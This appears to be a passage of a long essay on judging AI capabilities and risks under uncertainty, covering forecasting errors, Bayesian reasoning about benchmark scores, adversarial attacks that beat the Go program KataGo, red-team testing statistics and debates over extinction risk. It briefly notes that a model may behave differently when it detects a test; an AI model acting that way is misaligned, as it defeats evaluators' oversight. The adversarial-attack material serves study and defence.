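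The argument is consistent with some predictable changes in credence. In one of Carlsmith's examples, you are in a boat and 80 per cent sure that there is a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10 per cent chance of being large enough to kill you. If there isn't, you will pass a sign that says so. Your credence that you will die is 8 per cent now, and it will probably rise to 10 per cent when no sign appears, but it should not rise to 50 per cent.

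A person's later reaction may also be less reliable than their earlier one. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a fear of flying, who will think a crash far more likely once she is on the plane but should not adopt that estimate in advance. He trusts his future self more on AI, since his future self will have seen more evidence, but he calls this a judgement call. He also warns against keeping a low estimate just to be consistent, because if it was wrong, it is better to admit that and change it immediately.

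The same reasoning applies to forecasts of capabilities. Suppose an observer's credence that AI will soon master some skill doubles after each of three new models, rising from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. If her credences were sound, the chance of such a rise was at most 1 in 8. Suppose she had initially given a 20 per cent chance that she reacts too slowly to AI progress, in which case such a rise would happen half the time. After the third doubling, she should think it at least 50 per cent likely that she reacts too slowly. She then has good reason to estimate how the next model will probably change her credence, and to make part of that change before the model arrives.

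### Which surprises do people remember?

The run of doublings is strong evidence only if the observer did not go looking for it. Suppose she follows ten unrelated skills and notices only the one where her credence kept doubling. Even if her credences were sound, the chance of at least one such run could be as high as 74 per cent. If she takes this into account, her credence that she reacts too slowly should rise only from 20 to about 25 per cent.

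People are likely to conclude wrongly that forecasters always underestimate AI progress. The news covers machines that suddenly do something new rather than those that still can't, so people may remember ChatGPT but not the robots that haven't arrived. Progress in language came faster than researchers predicted in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, but progress in games and robotics came more slowly. Between 2017 and 2022, many people in the car industry made far too optimistic forecasts about self-driving cars.

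Selection can also make forecasters look too optimistic, because loud predictions tend to be extreme. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five predictions settled by September 2026, four were wrong because they expected too much, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

A fairer test uses questions set before the answers were known. In Steinhardt's first year, three of four results were above the central forecast. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters gave less than an even chance to each of the four AI achievements in the table, and in the AI Digest survey four of the five benchmark results beat the median. In total, 11 of the 13 results exceeded the forecasts. If each result had been equally likely to fall above or below the forecast, the chance of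 at least 11 falling above would have been about 1 per cent.

The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. MATH and MMLU appear in two of the three exercises, most of the other results also depended on better language models, and two of the 2025 results beat the median only slightly. The 11 may amount to three or four separate surprises. But among the errors with published figures, the largest were underestimates. Forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench and 38 on MATH, while their worst overestimate was 7 points, on software repairs.

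An observer can reasonably conclude that forecasters have underestimated progress in mathematics, programming and other tasks that language models do well. She should shift her median forecasts for such tasks towards faster progress and assign more probability to very fast progress. She has much less reason to do the same for robots, where the few recorded errors overestimated progress.

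## How far does unexplained skill carry over to other tasks?

An observer usually can't test every task she wants to know about. How far she should expect success on the tested tasks to carry over to different ones depends on the process behind the ability. If she doesn't know what that process is, she has to divide her credence among several possible processes and consider how each would perform on the new task.

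### Three mechanisms behind one score

Suppose a system gets a high score on a benchmark and the evaluator can think of three explanations. The system may have memorised the answers (credence 0.3), use a shortcut that happens to work on these tasks (0.4), or have a general method (0.3). All three explanations predict the same score, so more testing on the same benchmark will never show her which is correct.

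They make different predictions about a new kind of task. She thinks the system would succeed with probability 0.1 if it had memorised the benchmark, 0.3 if it used a shortcut and 0.85 if it had a general method. Her overall probability of success is

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.405

or about 0.41. The table shows how a few results on new tasks would change her credences.

| Results on new tasks | Memorisation | Shortcut | General method | Chance of success on the next new task |
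|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| One failure | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| One success | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Two successes | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Three successes | below 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

A single success on a new task more than doubles her credence in the general method. (That this credence and the chance of another success are both 0.63 is a coincidence.)

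The starting figure of 0.41 is right for a bet on one task but misleading for a plan that covers many. If she gives the system 100 tasks of the new kind, she should expect about 10, 30 or 85 successes, depending on the mechanism, and a result near 41 would be unusual under all three.

The table also assumes that the results are independent once the mechanism is fixed. If a mechanism can handle either every task of a given kind or none, further successes on the same kind provide no more evidence. She would then need successes on three different kinds to reach 0.94.

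### Separating a method from a cue

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) uses the board game Go to construct tasks on which a shortcut and a general method would give different answers. Players place stones on a grid and capture a group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. A group with one liberty left is in atari. The researchers gave a language model 1,000 pairs of positions and asked whether a move would leave a group in atari. The right answer was yes for the first position in each pair and no for the second.

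The model correctly answered yes to the first position in 73 per cent of pairs, but it got both positions right in only 14.6 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. In 58 per cent of pairs it answered yes to both. A tester who used only the first position of each pair would have missed this and might have concluded that the model had a fair grasp of the rule. The paper suggests that the model recognises features typical of groups with few liberties but does not reliably work out whether exactly one is left. It also did worse on larger groups, where there is more to keep track of.

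A failure can also mislead, because a system may have a sound method and not act on it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that on some puzzles, the middle layers of the chess program Leela's neural network found the winning move, but the final output was a different move. The network's look-ahead was working normally, and a learned preference for safety overrode its result. When the researchers steered the network away from safety concepts, it solved most of the puzzles. This is one reason for the evaluator to set the general method's success rate at 0.85 instead of 1, and to keep some credence in the general method after a failure.

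### A network that fails the easiest puzzles

Even a method that works on trillions of cases can fail unexpectedly on others. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He generated a million random boards, solved each with a conventional algorithm, and wrote each board and its solution as a string of symbols. The model learned to predict the next symbol, and so the next move.

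The model then solved 99.9 per cent of 3,000 new random boards. Memorisation can't explain this, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the model had trained on a million. But when Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from being solved, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved. It was also confident in these errors, giving its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent.

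The training data explains this. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so there was roughly a 28 per cent chance that the million training boards included even one, and a 0.1 per cent chance that the 3,000 test boards did. Every solution in the training data ended with a tile sliding into its final place, but almost always after dozens of other moves, so the model had almost no examples in which that was the first move.

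Researchers call this kind of unevenness jagged intelligence. Unlike a person, the model handles the hardest boards and fails the easiest. An evaluator who tested it on difficult puzzles and assumed it could solve the easy ones would have been wrong. Bhatia's model is tiny and learned from a single narrow source, so it provides little evidence about how common such gaps are in large commercial models, whose training data are far more varied. But its failures show that testing on a random sample can miss a gap completely, however large the sample looks.

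### The Go programs that lost to weak play

The most thoroughly studied gap of this kind is in KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. They used less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and their program won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

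The winning program plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily. It wins by luring KataGo into letting a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones be captured, a danger that human players can see coming. An observer who knew that KataGo beats professionals, and that amateurs beat the other program, would surely have predicted that KataGo would win. Human experts have since used the strategy without a computer's help, and it also works against other strong Go programs. Searching more positions gives KataGo only partial protection. It still lost 72 per cent of games when it searched ten million positions a move.

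According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, thinks it learned a way of counting liberties that works on groups that branch like a tree but fails on groups that form a ring. If he is right, KataGo uses a shortcut that is correct in almost every position in ordinary play, and no number of ordinary games would have distinguished it from proper counting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs.

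| Repair | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Add positions from the known attack to KataGo's training | It stopped losing to the original challenger, but a retrained challenger won up to 92% of games |
| Alternate attack and defence for nine rounds | The final version beat the earlier challengers, but a new one won 81% of games |
| Replace the network with one of a different design, a vision transformer | A new challenger won 78% of games, as Scientific American reported |

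Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. People find these variations hardly any harder than the original. The repaired programs had learned to defend against the rings they trained on, but that defence transferred poorly to other rings. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then lost a much larger fight. A challenger that exploited it won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version.

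The latest measurements seem to be for KataGo's May 2024 network, trained after its developer had added examples of both weaknesses to the training data. A new challenger won 56 per cent of games against it, even when KataGo used about a thousand times as much search as Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play. In 2026 AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, announced that it had switched to KataGo's new transformer networks, which play better and misread complicated fights less often. This is weak evidence that the old gap has closed, because neither stronger average play nor a transformer closed it before.

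Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Which description matters depends on who chooses the new tasks. If a system fails in one position in a million, a random test of 1,000 positions has a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a position. Someone who uses the system for ordinary work may never encounter one, but an opponent who knows how to steer towards one can make the system fail every time.

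### How people generalise from what they see

Few users run tests like these. Most see a handful of answers and guess what else the system can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the pattern of these guesses the human generalization function. It gives a person's credence that a model will answer one question correctly after she has seen how it answered another.

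In one study, people estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. When they did, the revisions were regular enough for a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would cause them. By BERT's estimates, people revise with an average probability of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

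Some natural inferences from one task to another were wrong. People who saw Llama-2 solve a problem about income and spending became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. It also correctly tracked players swapping positions in one question about a football match but failed to do so in an almost identical question.

Vafa and colleagues then asked how well people's expectations fit eight different models. Their score gives credit for confidence in answers that are right and for doubt about answers that are wrong, and the weight α on doubt reflects how costly mistakes are. It corresponds to a person who uses the model only when her credence in a correct answer is at least

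α ÷ (1 + α)

With α at 1, this threshold is 50 per cent, and GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. At a threshold of 99 per cent, it had the worst, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence when mistakes matter a lot. The ranking at 99 per cent is less certain than the loss of GPT-4's clear lead, because the best model there scored 0.392, the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and BERT's predictions stood in for people's actual beliefs.

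In their framework, a model can match or beat another on every question, yet a larger share of the answers users rely on can be wrong. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do advanced calculus but, oddly, not elementary calculus. Users who see the second model do advanced calculus will trust it with elementary calculus too, and it will get those questions wrong.

#### Judging by human difficulty

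In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) attribute such errors to what they call human projection, the assumption that whatever is hard for a person is hard for an AI system. People who assume this treat success on a hard task as strong evidence of ability and failure on an easy one as strong evidence against it. This reasoning is sound for schoolchildren but fails badly for Bhatia's puzzle solver.

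Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 per cent of them right, and the average person got 67 per cent. There was no detectable relation between how many people failed a problem and whether ChatGPT failed it, but participants expected one. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their forecast for ChatGPT by about 3 points and their forecast for a randomly chosen person by 6.5. After seeing one result, they revised their forecasts as projection predicts, most of all after a failure on an easy problem or a success on a hard one.

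Projection pushes people towards using AI for everything or for nothing. In a second experiment, people got 78 per cent of the easy problems and 23 per cent of the hard ones right, while the AI system got 66 per cent of each. The best policy was to give people the easy problems and the system the hard ones. After 60 rounds with feedback, 55 per cent of participants chose this policy and 34 per cent used AI for both kinds. When the system was described as a black box, without a name or other human touches, the figures were 73 and 15 per cent. The groups had fewer than 60 people each, and using AI for both kinds led to only slightly fewer correct answers. On ten problems of each kind, the best policy yields 14.4 correct answers on average, AI alone 13.2, and people alone 10.1.

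A third experiment used real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. The mistakes were all equally unhelpful to the person asking, but some were understandable, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy, and others were bizarre. Participants who saw the bizarre mistakes lost far more confidence in Dewey, and 39 per cent of them asked for a link to it, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the understandable ones.

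Dreyfuss and Raux regard this as an error, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful. They are right about Dewey's average quality. But an observer who doesn't know how a system works learns from a bizarre mistake that its abilities do not follow the human pattern. She should rely less on her sense of which tasks are easy for it, but she need not think much worse of it overall.

#### Expecting one general ability

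People also expect an AI system that is good at one task to be good at others. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated the scores of either another person or an AI system. Without feedback, participants expected the AI system to beat them by 3 points out of 12, and expected another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who got feedback on 16 rounds of questions still overrated AI slightly compared with equally accurate people. They also treated its scores in the four topics as much more strongly correlated than a person's, so they underestimated it on its best topics and overestimated it on its worst.

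All three studies used models that developers have long since replaced, so their accuracy figures don't describe current models. Vafa and colleagues tested eight, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2; Dreyfuss and Raux used ChatGPT 3.5; and Kelly and colleagues used variants of the still older UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT. The findings about people may last longer, although users who have spent years with AI systems may have learned to generalise differently.

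A more recent experiment, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), avoids the problem by using a scripted assistant instead of a real model. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. The 240 participants did ten trials of each task and estimated after each one how likely the assistant was to be right next time. Someone who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher than another participant's began the next task 3 to 4 points higher. Within each task, estimates moved in the right direction but, on average, only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied.

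That average combines two kinds of behaviour. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, found that 67 per cent of the reports did not change. Among those that did, the average change was about 95 per cent of what Bayes' rule required. The researchers warn that this doesn't make people nearly perfect Bayesians, because the figure leaves out everyone who should have changed their estimate and didn't. But some people who left the slider alone may have been right to. Someone who estimates the assistant's accuracy at 90 per cent, and gives that estimate the weight of 19 earlier answers, should raise it by only half a percentage point after another success.

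### The case for expecting some transfer

Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over between tasks as irrational, since the tasks were unrelated. That is too strict. The participants were dealing with what looked like a single system, and if systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, its performance on one task should have affected how they judged it on another.

Kelly and colleagues' participants have a similar defence. The researchers chose a separate model for each topic so that the AI system would match real people on that topic. Its strengths and weaknesses therefore copied a person's, whether or not a single model's would have. Participants misjudged this composite, but their expectation may have been reasonable for real AI systems.

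Results from 2025 suggest that an observer who had heard only about AI's progress in mathematics would have been right to expect progress on other tasks. The best scores on all five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey rose sharply within a year, although the benchmarks cover very different work. The odds of solving a very hard mathematics problem rose 34-fold, while the odds of success rose about 8-fold for both computer tasks and cybersecurity, and 3.5-fold for software repairs.

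These figures don't measure how far a single system's skill transfers. The best scores may belong to different systems, and developers were working on all these abilities at once. Quantities that grow over the same period will also be correlated even if neither affects the other. Comparing many systems at one time is a better test. In 2025, Dreyfuss and Raux called it a largely open question whether one ranking of systems would hold across all tasks.

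The strength of the correlation matters a great deal. Suppose that, across systems, scores on a benchmark and on a new kind of task follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. If a system is *z* standard deviations above average on the benchmark, then on the new task

expected position = *r* × *z*, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²)

The table applies this to a system two standard deviations above average on the benchmark.

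| Correlation | Expected position on the new task | Standard deviation | Chance of being above average | Chance of being two or more above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 74% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 93% | 16% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.44 | above 99.9% | 32% |

Even if performance on the two tasks has a correlation of 0.9, an outstanding system will probably be a little less outstanding on the new task. If the correlation is 0.3, we can infer little from its benchmark result except that it will probably be above average on the new task. Biswas and colleagues' participants carried over about a third of each standard deviation, which would be right if the correlation were about a third.

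An observer can use a correlation to forecast transfer without knowing the mechanism. Suppose 20 earlier systems had the same benchmark score as the evaluator's system, and 14 of them succeeded on the new kind of task. If her system resembles those, she could reasonably start from a 0.7 probability of success instead of 0.41. She would not need to decide how many of the earlier systems had a general method. Perhaps none did, and their developers had trained them on a wide range of examples that covered both kinds of task. In that case, the good record will not extend to tasks outside the range of those examples.

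Correlations between systems also cannot reveal a weakness that all of them share. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it, and its ranking in ordinary games would have predicted much about its results against professionals or rival programs. But the rivals had the same weakness, so comparing them with KataGo would not have exposed it.

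## What does an unexplained capability imply about harm?

A capability leads to harm only if several things happen. The system must really have the ability, and the ability must extend to a harmful task. Someone must then use it for that task, or the system must do so itself while working as an agent. Finally, the defences must fail. The chance of harm is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

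P(harm) = P(ability) × P(extends, given ability) × P(use, given extension) × P(defences fail, given use)

Suppose a system finds security flaws in programs written for a contest, and the evaluator wants to know whether it could attack software that companies rely on. As in the leak example, her credences are 0.1 for a general method, 0.05 for leaked answers and 0.85 for neither. Either a general method or leaked answers would make the system reliable in the contest, but only a general method would work on the companies' software. She guesses the last two steps. The system then solves three contest problems.

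| Step | Probability before | Probability after three successes |
|---|---|---|
| The system is reliable in the contest | 0.15 | above 0.99 |
| The ability extends to companies' software | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Someone uses it for an attack | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The defences fail | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Harm | 0.6% | 4% |

The successes make the first step almost certain. They don't change the second figure, because leaked answers would explain them equally well. But her overall credence that the system could attack companies' software has risen from 0.10 to 0.67, so she is now less certain whether it could.

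The contest provides no evidence about the last two steps, which depend on people and institutions. The chance that somebody misuses an ability also grows as more people get access to it. If each of 1,000 users has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one will do so is 63 per cent.

Multiplying average probabilities can underestimate the risk when the steps share a cause. Suppose defences are equally likely to be weak or strong. If they are weak, the chance of an attack is 0.4 and the chance that it succeeds is 0.9. If they are strong, both chances are 0.1. The averages are 0.25 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.125, but the true chance of a successful attack is 0.185, because attacks are more likely when the defences are weak.

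### Harm that begins at a threshold

Some harms become possible only when an ability reaches a certain level. If the evaluator's beliefs about the level follow a normal distribution, the chance that it is above the threshold is

P(above threshold) = Φ((expected level − threshold) ÷ standard deviation)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point. The table shows what happens when her uncertainty widens but her expectation stays the same.

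| Where harm begins | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 | Standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two units above the expected level | 2.3% | 16% | 31% |
| At the expected level | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One unit below the expected level | 84% | 69% | 60% |

Wider uncertainty moves any estimate an agent makes of the probability of harm towards 50 per cent. Her estimate rises if she thought the system was probably too weak to cause harm, and falls if she thought it was probably strong enough. An impressive result will usually also raise the level of capability she expects. If her standard deviation is 1 and harm begins two units above the level she expected, raising that level by one unit increases her probability of harm from 2.3 to 16 per cent. If her standard deviation also doubles, the probability is 31 per cent.

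She may not know the threshold either. If her estimates of the threshold and the ability each have a standard deviation of 1, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the first figure in the table rises from 2.3 to 7.9 per cent.

The size of the harm may also depend on how far the ability exceeds the threshold. Suppose each further unit of ability adds the same amount of harm. When the threshold is two units above her expectation, doubling the standard deviation makes the expected harm about 20 times as large, although the probability of harm rises only sevenfold. When the threshold is one unit below her expectation, the same doubling makes harm less likely but still raises the expected amount from 1.08 to 1.40, because very high ability is now more probable. If harm levels off above the threshold, this effect is weaker or disappears.

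### Why only the mean matters for a single event

An observer may be uncertain about the probability of harm, but for a single event this uncertainty doesn't affect the expected harm. Suppose she thinks the chance of an accident that would cost £1,000 is equally likely to be 0.1 or 19.9 per cent. Her expected loss is half of £1 plus half of £199, or £100, the same as if she knew the chance was 10 per cent.

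This is consistent with the threshold table, where wider uncertainty about the *ability* mattered because it changed the average probability of harm. For a given average, the spread of possible probabilities around it does not affect the expected loss.

An agent's mean estimate of a risk can be far from her median. If she is 90 per cent sure that the risk is 1 in 10,000 and 10 per cent sure that it is 1 in 10, the median is 1 in 10,000 but the mean is about 1 in 100. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest on forecasting AI, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He prefers to report that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. That fairly describes what he thinks the world is probably like, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean, because it includes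 the less likely worlds where the risk is high.

The spread of possible probabilities does matter when there are several events. Suppose ten systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing an accident. The chance of at least one accident is 65 per cent. If the systems instead share an unknown chance that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 19.9 per cent, the chance of at least one accident is only 45 per cent. The expected number of accidents is one in both cases, but in the second the accidents are more likely to come in clusters. The spread also matters if the observer can learn more before deciding.

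### When the argument for safety may be wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that a report's estimate of a risk is only correct if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates a risk at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 per cent if it were. The possibility of a flaw adds 10 in a million, so the total risk is about 11 in a million. More than nine tenths of that total comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

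Ord and colleagues use several records to estimate how often arguments are flawed. One study of medical journals estimated that 0.1 to 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. The model or the underlying theory can also be wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

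Their main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. For one collider, physicists had calculated that the risk from an exotic form of matter was less than 2 in a billion a year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 per cent, far more than the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, two other researchers noticed that the argument had overlooked a selection effect. People could only ever observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The researchers' corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion a year, so in this case a flawed safety argument did not mean that the experiment was dangerous.

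The hardest quantity to estimate is the risk if the argument is wrong. In the one-in-a-million example, an estimate of 0.01 per cent gives a total risk of 1.1 in a million, while an estimate of 50 per cent gives about 500 in a million. Salmon raised the same difficulty about the catch-all hypothesis.

Ord and colleagues accept that the possibility of error can generally lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but they argue that it is more likely to raise a tiny estimate, because almost any other figure would be higher. It is more likely to lower a very high estimate. If an argument gives a 99 per cent chance of disaster, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 50 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 94 per cent.

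A second objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster. That answer works because people understand pencils. When an observer can't explain how a system does what it already does, her failure to imagine how it could cause harm should reassure her much less.

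A second independent argument can reduce the risk from error. If two arguments for the one-in-a-million figure each have a 0.1 per cent chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only once in a million cases, and the total risk falls from 11 in a million to almost exactly 1. If they share an assumption and are both flawed once in 10,000 cases, the total risk is 2 in a million. Testing an AI system's abilities and limiting its internet access are fairly independent safeguards, but two tests by the same team with similar questions are not.

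### What a good track record can establish

Many philosophers think an observer can trust a system without knowing how it works. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend computational reliabilism, the view that researchers are justified in believing a computer simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow the example of an espresso machine. Its owner can expect a good cup tomorrow because the machine is reliable, whether or not she could repair it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises the view as saying that people can establish a black box's reliability without understanding its inner workings.

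A record without failures puts a limit on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, independently, it gets through *n* trials without failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

upper bound on *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

at 95 per cent confidence. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. To bring the bound down to one in a million, an evaluator would need 3 million clean trials.

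This bound may still be too weak for a system with many users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that developers test a model on far fewer queries than it will receive after release. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, which would allow up to 1,000 failures a day in a system that handles a million daily queries.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the evaluator considers harm rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent equally likely. If 520 test prompts produce no harm, her credence in the higher rate falls from 50 to 7 per cent. If the two rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same result lowers it only to 44 per cent. Clean tests are therefore much weaker evidence about rare harms than about common ones.

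Better tests help more than larger ones. Kaur considers a team of testers who can provoke harm from a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time and from an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. One failed attempt by this team is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harm would be for deciding whether the harm rate is 0.1 or 0.05 per cent. If the team could also provoke harm from acceptable models 90 per cent of the time, a failed attempt would not help distinguish them from dangerous ones.

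The 3/*n* bound covers only the failures an evaluator is counting. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. It builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If six kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session will bring a new kind is about 0.6 per cent. The paper's method gives an upper bound that remains valid even if developers check it repeatedly and stop testing as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary bound would then be too low, because the developers would tend to stop after a lucky run.

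#### Whether future cases resemble past ones

All these bounds assume that future cases resemble past ones, or differ from them in a known way. Durán and Formanek make a similar assumption when they say that a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one. An observer who cannot explain the process may not know which similarities matter. For example, KataGo's record in ordinary games did not reveal its weakness against rings of stones. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, so its record in tests may not resemble its behaviour elsewhere.

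Reliabilists consider more than track records. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defines reliability as a tendency to give true results and looks for signs of it in how people build, test and use an algorithm, and in how well the algorithm fits established science. He discusses a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 per cent accuracy, and argues that its makers still had no reason to believe that a person was a criminal because of his face. He also accepts that a system may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but only a fraction of its results matched local doctors' judgement in South Korea and Denmark.

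*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises another difficulty with the natural rule that, when a doctor and an AI system disagree about a patient, one should believe whichever is more reliable. The system may be more reliable across all patients and the doctor more reliable for patients of one kind, so the answer depends on which patients one compares them on.

An evaluator can use Ord and colleagues' formula to account for the chance that a system's record no longer applies. If she starts with equal credence in every failure rate and then sees 3,000 trials without a failure, she expects a failure rate of about 0.03 per cent. Suppose she also thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the next case will be of a different kind, on which the system would fail 10 per cent of the time. Her probability of failure on the next case is then about 0.23 per cent, and it will stay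 above 0.2 per cent no matter how many more clean trials of the old kind she runs. A clean record can therefore be a good reason to trust a system with familiar work, but it is a much weaker reason to expect the system to remain harmless after an update or when somebody is trying to misuse it.

### Does radical uncertainty make disaster unlikely?

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He responds with "radical agnosticism" and considers every specific scenario unlikely, including human extinction. He also thinks people who keep reasoning about such futures become too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how it might hold together.

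The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He describes the fallacy as arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that uncertainty would not be a reason to relax.

Alexander considers three ways to complete the argument. The first is that new inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the base rate is close to zero. He answers that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which suggests a base rate close to 100 per cent. Choosing between the two rates, he says, needs a further argument. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. But people can divide the future into as many outcomes as they like, and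 those outcomes need not be equally likely. Even if they were, and 20 of the 100 were disasters, each would have a probability of 1 per cent but the chance of disaster would be 20 per cent. The third is that anything unproven should be given a probability of zero, which he rejects outright.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, which is to assign a probability of 50 per cent, has a similar weakness. Someone who knows only that exactly one of three outcomes will occur cannot give each 50 per cent. He uses the rule mainly to argue that anyone with a different figure needs a reason for it. That requirement also applies to his own estimate of a 33 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction.

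Alexander is right that uncertainty alone does not make a system safe. In the threshold table, widening the evaluator's uncertainty raised a low risk and lowered a high one. An observer who becomes more uncertain about AI should therefore move away from both extremes, and "a distant possibility" is close to one of them. Alexander's reply does not defeat Cowen's separate argument that the stability of recent decades is ending anyway, so refusing to develop AI would not preserve it. That is a reason to compare the risks of developing AI with the risks of not developing it, but not to think that either is small.

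### Can anyone estimate these risks?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore numerical estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics and a record of smaller impacts. For extinction by AI, there are no similar past events and no reliable theory, so estimates rest on personal judgement and vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

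You can't tell whose estimate to trust from a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

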